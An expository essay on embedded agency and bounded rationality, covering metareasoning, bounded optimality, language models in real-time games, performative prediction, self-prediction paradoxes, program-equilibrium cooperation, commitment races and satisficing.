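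*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) assumes that the agent will never think again after the current step, because looking further ahead takes too much computation. Lin accepts that this overlooks later improvements, but the agent repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still resume thinking later. This works for a robot that can plan again after each move, but it doesn't help in the coin game, which ends as soon as the agent answers.

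### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An agent can stop thinking at any moment only if it already has an answer to act on. An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer quickly and keeps improving it, so the agent can interrupt it and use the best answer so far. For example, a program that plans delivery routes might start with a workable route and then look for changes that shorten it.

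A performance profile shows how good an agent's answer is after each amount of thinking time. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, takes an example profile and subtracts a penalty that grows steadily as the agent waits. The agent does best if it acts after about 2.5 units of time. If it thinks for more than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

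When a profile rises ever more slowly, the agent should stop once another second of thinking improves the answer by less than a second costs. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, simulate a machine that sorts letters by reading their postcodes. In their simulation, a neural network that runs for t seconds is right a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of the time. If waiting costs c per second, the best running time is

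$$t^*=\frac{1}{0.9}\ln\frac{0.9}{c}$$

With a penalty of 0.1 per second, the best network takes 2.4 seconds and is right 89% of the time. With a penalty of 0.01 per second, it takes 5.0 seconds and is right 99% of the time. Reducing the penalty tenfold only about doubles the best time to take, because the first few seconds bring most of the improvement.

An agent can do this calculation only if it knows the profile and how much it loses by waiting. According to the textbook, an agent typically doesn't know how much a little more reasoning would help. It may not know its deadline either, and a rival may act first.

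### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of more thinking also takes thought. Deciding whether that estimate is worth making takes thought too, and so on without end.

Lin studied this regress using an agent that either thinks or acts at each step, in a world that may change while it thinks. A Mars rover, for example, might be planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. Lin proved that finding the best division between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. However, the method in the proof requires running the planning program to the end and recording every state it passes through, so an agent that used it would solve its planning problem before deciding how long to spend on it. The agent would also have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is a further metareasoning problem. Lin concludes that optimal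 metareasoning is "utterly impractical".

Conitzer and Sandholm found that metareasoning can be hard even for an agent that knows exactly how much each computation will help. In their example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m., and a computer can improve the routes in any of them. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5 units, by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The best way to use five hours may therefore be a bad start on the best way to use six.

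Finding the best way to divide time among many such problems is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The difficulty comes from performance profiles (curves of solution quality over time) that stay flat for a while before they rise, as when an algorithm needs time to set up. If every profile shows diminishing returns from the start, the agent can give each extra minute to the problem that will improve most.

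This first result is not much of an obstacle in practice. There are only about 45,000 ways to divide 300 whole minutes among three cities, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Even with many cities, the company could work out the best division one city at a time, storing the best saving for each number of minutes.

Two of their other results seem more serious. Suppose an agent must choose one of several actions but has time to evaluate only some of them. Deciding which to evaluate first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This holds even if the agent can evaluate each action only once, with two possible outcomes. The third problem, choosing a limited number of tests to work out what state the world is in, is in general PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long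 it takes.

These results concern perfect metareasoning. An agent can end the regress by using a quick rule to decide when to stop, without asking whether the rule is the best one. If a check takes one millisecond and the agent makes one after every 99 milliseconds of thinking, it spends only 1% of its time on metareasoning. The check may be wrong, but its errors may do less harm than the delay from a better check.

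### Judging the program instead of each thought

A cheap rule for stopping might be the best the agent can do, but comparing the possible deliberations about a single decision won't show this, because some longer deliberation may always have led to a better choice. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge the agent's whole program. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l achieves when it runs on machine M in a set of environments E. The program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on M does better:

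$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,E)$$

Here L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so a program that computes for too long before acting gets a lower score. Any metareasoning is part of the program, so the score already reflects the time it takes, and this avoids an infinite regress of reasoning about how long to reason.

Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with two older standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is usually impossible. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its move. A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite, because the machine can run only finitely many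 programs and at least one of them must do best.

Their mail sorter is an example of such a program. It has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, and the arrival time isn't known in advance. It can use any of 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the best reading it has completed, or rejects it if no reading is complete. A slow network reads more accurately but is more likely to run out of time.

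A machine that runs a fast network and then a slower one can use the fast network's answer if the next letter arrives before the slower network finishes. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and rejected letters are worth nothing. The best single network takes two seconds and sorts 67% of letters correctly overall. If the machine instead runs the one-second network and then the three-second one, its answer is 59% accurate after one second and 93% accurate after four, and it sorts 74% of letters correctly overall.

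Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence of networks. In their simulation, which also took account of rejected letters and sorting speed, the sorter did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, without extra hardware. As letters arrived less regularly, the sequence performed about as well as before, and its advantage over the single network grew.

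Their strict standard depends on the exact machine and the exact pattern of deadlines, so they also define a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The same k must work for every environment above some level of complexity. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare the running times of algorithms.

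With the looser standard, one program can handle every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on. Suppose a rival program has run for t seconds. The first run in the series that lasts at least t seconds takes less than 2t, and the shorter runs before it take less time in total than it does. The series therefore produces an answer at least as good as the rival's within 4t seconds, or within t seconds on a machine four times as fast. With a five-second deadline, for example, runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total, which is less than 20. On the faster machine, this program sorted mail better than the best sequence did on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

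A fourfold slowdown can still matter a great deal to an embedded agent, which can't switch to a faster brain or computer when a deadline is near. A pedestrian who takes four seconds instead of one to judge whether to cross will miss the chance. The program also needs a way to decide when to stop. If there is a deadline, a warning just before it is enough. If each second of delay makes the outcome a little worse instead, someone has to specify how good an answer the program should accept.

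### Who finds the best program?

A more basic objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be infeasible. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs must be the best at tournament chess, but nobody can search through them all. Russell and Subramanian say that strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve for agents more complicated than their mail sorter.

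The definition also doesn't count the time and computation needed to find the program. This is reasonable if a designer, a training process or evolution finds the program before the agent has to act, much as people train a weather model before anyone asks for a forecast. But an agent that has to improve its own program while events continue must use its own time and computation for the search, so the regress returns. Russell and Subramanian suggest that an agent whose program is too small for one design to last would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

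The problem has a partial solution for agents built from learned rules. Suppose each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and the estimates of how good the rules are have errors of at most ε_q. The resulting sequence of rules is then within ε + 2ε_q of the best possible sequence. If both errors are one percentage point, the mail sorter is at most three points less accurate than it would be with the best sequence. So learning can come close to the best program when the possible programs are sequences of such rules, but the theorem doesn't apply to programs in general.

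Bounded optimality also treats the agent's machine as separate from its environment. The environment changes while the program runs, but it cannot damage the machine or rewrite the program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, removes this separation. In their model, the environment computes the agent, limits its time and memory, and can modify it. They judge a starting program by the expected utility of everything that follows, including futures in which the environment changes that program.

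This matters when thinking has physical side effects. A robot that plans for longer may drain its battery or overheat, and in Orseau and Ring's model this counts against the program like any other bad result. The model describes Emmy's situation much better than bounded optimality does, but it is even less practical for designing her, because a designer would have to predict how the whole environment might affect every possible starting program.

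### Bees and language models under time pressure

Some animals take longer over a decision when mistakes have worse consequences. In 2003 Lars Chittka and colleagues trained bumblebees to choose between artificial flowers of similar colours. Some bees were consistently faster than others and made more errors. When the researchers penalised errors instead of leaving them unrewarded, each bee slowed down and became more accurate.

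Wald's test predicts the same change. If a wrong answer in the coin game loses 1 instead of earning nothing, and each toss costs 0.01, the best lead rises from four to six. The agent then makes 25 tosses on average instead of 13, and its error rate falls from 16% to 8%. The bees' behaviour fits this, but it doesn't show that they chose the best balance between speed and accuracy.

Language models have much more trouble with this balance. Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces. Their games advanced one step after a set number of tokens, whether or not the model had finished reasoning. They ran each agent 32 times in each setting and scored it from 0 to 1.

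| Agent | From 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000 | From easy games to hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plans at length | 0.92 to 0.05 | – |
| Reacts at every step | little change | 0.89 to 0.15 |
| Does both at once | 0.90 to 0.58 | 0.88 to 0.50 |

The agent that planned and acted at the same time ran two models in parallel. One kept planning, while the other read the unfinished plans and chose an action before each step. The games were very slow by human standards because the models took about six minutes to produce 8,000 tokens.

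*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on six kinds of much faster game, including *Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*. The models received text descriptions of the games and were scored from 0 to 100 on their progress. The paper compared GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons for about 19 seconds before each action, with Jev, which takes about half a second to choose from a list of actions. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each decision, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

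Even a short delay can make a good decision fatal. In one game of *Snake*, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it observed the board. But the model took 824 milliseconds to respond and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had moved down one square before it turned, and it hit an obstacle.

Speed alone didn't guarantee a high score either. The ten fast decision models that Pan and colleagues tested all responded in under a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62, and the second slowest model scored highest.

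Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to improve the fast one between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1-sol gave no help during play. The process cost about $24. This is a modest form of bounded optimality, because the slow thinking goes into improving the program instead of into each decision. But the method relied on saved games that the slow model could replay, and many real situations don't allow such practice.

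Training can also teach a model how long to think. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* compares versions of the same small language model trained in different ways to play *Frogger* and *Snake*. When the games sped up from one update every 400 tokens to one every 50, a version trained on games that paused while it thought lost at least 97% of its reward. A version trained on games that kept running lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new kind.

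In *Snake*, with an update every 50 tokens, practice on moving games accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Showing the model each new state of the game while it was still thinking raised the score to 0.60, and starting with slow games that gradually sped up raised it to 0.85. Another version of the model, trained to act without reasoning, responded almost instantly but never did better than the version trained to reason in moving games, even at the highest speed.

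## What happens when an agent predicts itself or another predictor?

A coin lands the same way whatever anyone predicts, but people may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast about themselves. Suppose a polling company publishes a forecast of turnout at an election. The higher the forecast, the more people decide that their own vote won't matter and stay at home. If the company forecasts that a fraction x of the electorate will vote, the actual turnout is

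$$R(x)=0.8-0.5x$$

If a turnout forecast of x leads to a turnout of 0.8 − 0.5x, then a forecast of 80% leads to a turnout of 40%, and a forecast of 40% leads to a turnout of 60%. The only forecast that comes true is the solution to x = 0.8 − 0.5x, which is x = 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that effects like this made accurate economic forecasting impossible in general. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, argued instead that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast.

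*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a graphical version of the argument. It plots the outcome against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1, and adds the diagonal on which the two are equal. The outcome curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

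The argument fails if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose everyone in a town goes to the beach when the forecast says that less than half the town will be there, and nobody goes otherwise. Then every forecast will be wrong.

The cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things like choices. Suppose the electorate has 1,000 people, and any half-vote in the formula rounds up. A forecast of 533 votes leads to 534, a forecast of 534 leads to 533, and no other forecast comes true either. The objection is correct, but the best forecast here is off by only one vote. The objection matters much more when the forecast is about one person who must choose between two options.

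A correct forecast may also exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. If the forecast has only half the expected effect, turnout is 0.8 − 0.25x, and a forecast of 53.3% produces a turnout of 66.7%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

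A forecaster who doesn't know R can try trial and error, publishing each turnout as the next forecast. Starting from 80%, this gives 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%, and the error halves each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general result of this kind, that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on new data converges if the model affects the data weakly enough. If turnout were 1 − x, the forecasts would alternate between 80% and 20% forever, although a forecast of 50% would come true.

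*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can be calibrated even if people's response to the forecast isn't continuous. In the beach example, the forecaster could announce 49.9% on half the days and 50.1% on the others. The forecasts and the attendance would then both average 50%, and the forecasts would pass any test that treats 49.9% and 50.1% almost alike. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people respond, and the calibration error after n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But each day's forecast in this example still misses the attendance by about 50 percentage points, so it is of little use to anyone planning a trip.

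A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be less accurate than any alternative. Suppose that whatever probability a newspaper gives for a bank run becomes the true probability. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both always right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call gaining accuracy by influencing the outcome "steering", in contrast to "learning". A newspaper that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer a forecast of 0%, which prevents the run, to one of 100%, which causes it.

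Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy may not even produce an honest forecast. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports their true belief, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. According to *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forecaster who maximises such a score may misreport when the report does affect the outcome, even if an honest forecast exists. Suppose a road is jammed with probability 0.8 − 0.5x when a navigation service gives a probability of x. The service's expected squared error is

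$$0.8-2.1x+2x^2$$

This is lowest at x = 52.5%, when the true probability of a jam is 53.75%. The honest forecast is 53.3%, as in the election. The distortion is small because drivers respond only moderately to the forecast, but in the bank example the same incentive pushes the forecaster to 0% or 100%.

### An agent that defies predictions

Scriven (1965) argues in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that secrecy can't always protect a forecast that publication would spoil. He imagines a person whose strongest wish is to prove a predictor wrong. If this person knows the predictor's data and can do the same calculation, they can work out the secret prediction and do something else. Scriven concludes that nobody could rationally predict the choice, even in a deterministic world.

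A vaguer forecast can still be correct. If the person has 100 options and an outsider knows which one the predictor has named, the outsider can be sure that the person will choose one of the other 99. But if the options seemed equally likely beforehand, this forecast gives only 0.014 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for naming the actual choice. Scriven notes that confidence rises as the information in a forecast falls.

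He also claims that the person can defy statistical forecasts. If the forecast is that the person will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, the person can choose from that half (100 − r)% of the time instead. This strategy fails when r is 50, because the two percentages are then equal. *Fixed points and free will* argues more generally that if an agent reads a forecast of the probabilities of its own actions, and the actual probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, then at least one possible forecast must be correct. The person could still make every forecast wrong if his response jumped at some point instead of varying continuously, as it does for the people in the beach example.

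In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson showed that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor can finish predicting the avoider and that the avoider can finish repeating the predictor's calculation. How much computation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each has to run the other's calculation in full and then take at least one more step. If the avoider uses a million steps, the predictor needs more than a million, but then the avoider needs more than that, so no pair of numbers of steps is enough for both.

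If only the predictor finishes its computation, the prediction is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power, and that for any predictor there could be such an avoider. Scriven's argument requires both to have enough computing power against each other, and they see no reason to believe this is possible. Letting the avoider think for as long as necessary doesn't make the argument work, because the predictor can then do the same and neither ever finishes.

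Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven seems convincing. On their account, whether a person is predictable depends on whether the person or the predictor has more computing power. This fits Wolpert's second demon theorem, under which two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other, though one may infer the other.

Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. A program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. When n is a million, that is about 0.14% more steps, ignoring constant factors. The time hierarchy theorem rules out doing this in substantially fewer steps than the simulated program takes. To finish before Bob acts, Alice has to use a faster machine, and she also needs detailed information about his brain.

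A predictor can often succeed against real people with much simpler methods. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked users to press G or H in any order they liked and tried to guess the next key. It only looked for patterns in the user's earlier keystrokes, but it regularly guessed right about 70% of the time.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that predicts itself has a further difficulty, because its prediction is part of how it chooses. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it took each of them. Suppose it already knows that it won't take option A. The probability of a result B given A is

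$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant use an example in which the choice ought to be trivial. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its world. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

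If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove P itself.

Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, since 5 is more than 0. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

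An agent with less time to search would have found nothing and taken the $10. The agent that searched longer cannot learn from its mistake, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees what happens.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. Looking at short proofs first helps in this simple world, but if the world is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be the shortest. Uncertainty about the agent's hardware often doesn't help, because the agent might believe that it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and expect other bad results from the damage.

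The agent could also occasionally take each action at random and observe the results. This works in many cases, but the result of a random action may differ from the result of a policy of taking that action. Suppose a mind-reading interviewer is hiring a security guard. The interviewer would reject an applicant who planned to steal, but couldn't foresee a rare, random theft, which might therefore go unpunished.

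Commenters on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) discuss another repair, the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will take an action, it takes a different one. A proof system that proves only truths can therefore never prove in advance what the agent will do, which breaks the loop. But Garrabrant warns in the comments that an agent with an erratic proof search might miss "I take the $5" and still find "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would restart the loop.

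Garrabrant also shows how the problem can return when an agent reasons about another agent. Suppose the agent and its twin run the same program and face the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own action, it might prove that its twin takes the $5. It could then prove both that taking the $10 pays more and that taking the $10 pays nothing. If the agent takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, the twin does too, which makes the proof about the twin correct.

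People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think, absurdly, that they would take the $5 only if they were blind, but they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands well enough to write down.

### When it pays not to simulate the predictor

Extra computing power can also hurt an agent that uses it to predict someone else. In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed an example he called Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

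In Drescher's version, the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor exactly, so it does this, learns what is in the closed box, and treats the contents as fixed. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

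An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might reason that the predictor has probably foreseen its choice, whatever it chooses. It would then take only the closed box and get $1 million. Some philosophers think even this agent should take both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box. On their view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. But an agent that could choose its own program before the predictor examined it would have a clear reason to choose one that takes only the closed box.

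A powerful agent could get the $1 million by deciding how to act before it runs the simulation, and then keeping to that decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which this kind of commitment reduces a player's average loss. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she commits beforehand to never showing her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game.

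### Cooperating by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. A program often called FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots with unlimited time to search both cooperate. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

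It wasn't obvious that this would work for programs with limited searches, because the proof that Löb's theorem promises might be too long to find. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for this case, which he published in 2019. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □ with subscript m mean "there is a proof of at most m characters that". Roughly, suppose a proof system can show, for all large enough k, that

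$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\;\rightarrow\;p(k)$$

If the limit f(k) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, the system can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For two FairBots that read proofs of up to k characters, p(k) is the statement that both cooperate, and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, both bots find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The theorem then gives one general proof that covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so the complete proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. If the general proof took 100,000 characters, a limit of a million would be more than enough.

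The programs cooperate without becoming easy to exploit, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system proves only truths. But even a limited search for a proof can take very long. With an alphabet of just two symbols, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters, so a practical version would need a much better way to find proofs than trying them all. The programs also have to show each other their code, which people and animals can't do.

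FairBots can predict each other because each is designed to do what the other does. But Scriven's avoider tries to do something other than what the predictor predicts, so the avoider and the predictor can't both succeed, however long they search for proofs.

### Making mutual prediction consistent

When players want different things, a consistent prediction may have to be a probability. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The questions have the form "is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?". One such program works like Scriven's avoider. It asks whether it will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite:

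$$M=1-O(M,\,0.5)$$

If the oracle always answers 1, for yes, the program always returns 0, and if it always answers 0, the program always returns 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. A reflective oracle can answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem, as Simon's argument did.

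Agents with a reflective oracle can therefore predict one another without contradiction, which is why reflective AIXI uses one to restore realizability. No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle, but later work showed that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the answers of one such oracle. The agent has no general way to know when the guesses have settled, so an agent with a deadline faces much the same difficulty as with Solomonoff's predictor.

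In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a framework that builds on reflective oracles. Each agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe, including the agent's own actions. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, Blackwell and Dubins's guarantee applies, even when other agents in that universe are also learning. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents whose hypotheses include every computable universe can meet this condition, although the agents themselves aren't computable. Like Solomonoff's predictor, these agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions.

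A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same piece of program can describe both. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it, and treats its own actions as evidence about theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose it believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability q, whichever choice it makes (for an exact copy, q is 1). Cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth 5 − 4q, so the agent cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

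Whether an agent should reason like this is controversial. According to causal decision theory, it should count only what its action causes, and its choice doesn't cause its twin's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the alternative, evidential decision theory, as the rational one for embedded agents. Their agents also need to stay somewhat uncertain about their own behaviour, or they will face the same 0/0 as any other agent that knows it won't take an action.

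Like AIXI, the framework assumes unlimited computing power, so no embedded agent could run it. Meulemans and colleagues offer it as a possible gold standard and suggest that it is relevant to AI models that predict both their observations and their own actions. It shows that mutual prediction can be consistent, but it doesn't provide a method for an agent with limited computing power to predict another agent by a deadline.

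### Committing before thinking

In the card game, Alice gains by committing before she sees her card. In some conflicts, an agent might gain by committing before it has thought about its opponent. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019.

Suppose two drivers are heading straight towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. A driver who first spends time predicting the opponent may discover that the opponent has already thrown away the wheel. Swerving is then the best response, so the more careful thinker loses. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, when each knows least about the other.

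If both drivers commit, they crash. Let q be the chance that the other driver has also committed. Committing has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 100q, which is higher than the −1 from swerving only if q is below about 2%. An agent that hasn't yet thought about the other driver can hardly be about 98% sure that the other driver hasn't committed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the race happens only if agents give in to early commitments. Suppose two people have to divide $10, and the first commits to refusing anything less than $6. The second thinks $5 is fair, and accepts the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing from the demand, however early they made it. But the second person also has to adopt their policy in advance. If two people disagree about what is fair, both may refuse and end up with nothing.

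An early commitment also works only if the other agent sees it and believes it. Throwing away the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver isn't looking or can't tell that the wheel was real. The agent may also not know enough to make a good commitment. Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. The theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, and an embedded agent keeps discovering possibilities it hadn't considered.

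An agent could avoid some of this by committing only to refuse extreme demands and deciding everything else after it has had time to think. It would lose some advantage against opponents who yield easily, but it would be less likely to commit itself to a disastrous outcome.

### Predicting a better player

An agent can often predict a more capable agent without simulating it. Suppose an amateur watches a chess game between a grandmaster and a much weaker player. The amateur can be confident that the grandmaster will win, even though the amateur can't foresee the grandmaster's moves. Anyone who could always foresee those moves could play just as well by making them.

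This is sometimes called Vingean prediction, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining what minds greater than our own would do. It keeps accuracy by giving up precision. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, and a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 800 points, this is 0.99. A forecast of the result has only three possible answers, so its precision is about 1.6 bits. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so forecasting each of the grandmaster's moves in a 40-move game would take almost 200 bits. The amateur can do without them, because many different sequences of moves lead to the same result.

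The forecast depends on knowing what the grandmaster wants. If the grandmaster were trying to lose, the same skill would make a loss almost certain. The forecast also depends on the record of past games. An agent that builds a more capable successor and wants to know whether to trust it may not have a similar record.

Proof can't fully replace that record. To prove that everything its successor proves is true, an agent that uses the same proof system as its successor would have to prove, for every statement P, that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every P, including false ones. So an agent with a consistent proof system can't give its successor blanket approval. Logical inductors avoid part of the problem by relying on probabilities. They learn to trust their own future beliefs in the long run, but an agent has to decide about its first successor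 before then.

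## How do limits on prediction change which actions are best?

An agent with poor forecasts can often do better by choosing actions that depend less on them. For example, it can take the first option that is good enough instead of forecasting the results of every option to find the best one.

### Accepting what is good enough

Much of economic theory assumes that people know every available option, work out what each would lead to and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence people could do this in any complicated situation. He suggested that they set a minimum that would satisfy them, called an aspiration level, then consider options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. In 1956 he called this satisficing.

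Satisficing needs less precision than maximising, because the agent has to judge only whether an option is good enough, not how good it is. Simon tried it on two chess positions. The next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ ways, but he could decide after examining fewer than 100 of them because he was looking only for a clearly good move. An agent that finds nothing good enough can lower its aspiration level or look for new options, and it can raise the level if good options are easy to find.

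One of Simon's examples is selling a house. Suppose the seller gets one offer a week for four weeks, each equally likely to be anywhere from £200,000 to £300,000. She must answer each offer before the next arrives, and she has to sell by the fourth week. If she knows all this, she can find the best rule by working backwards. In the last week she must take the offer she gets, which is £250,000 on average, so in the third week she should refuse anything less than that. The same reasoning gives the lowest offers she should accept in the first two weeks.

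| Lowest offer the seller accepts before the last week | Average price |
|---|---|
| Best rule: £269,500, then £262,500, then £250,000 | £274,200 |
| Always £260,000 | £273,500 |
| Always £290,000 | £262,200 |
| Always £210,000 | £255,000 |

A seller who simply holds out for £260,000 loses less than £1,000 on average compared with the best rule.

Economists disagree about whether satisficing is a separate standard of rationality or just maximisation with search costs included. In George Stigler's 1961 analysis of search, a buyer maximises by looking until another look would cost more than it is likely to save. The seller's best rule is also a series of aspiration levels, so a maximiser can behave exactly like a satisficer. Simon accepted that an agent could calculate the best level if it knew the costs and gains of searching, but his central argument was that it usually doesn't. To find the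 best rule, the seller needs the probabilities of all future offers. Simon expected a seller without them to start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers.

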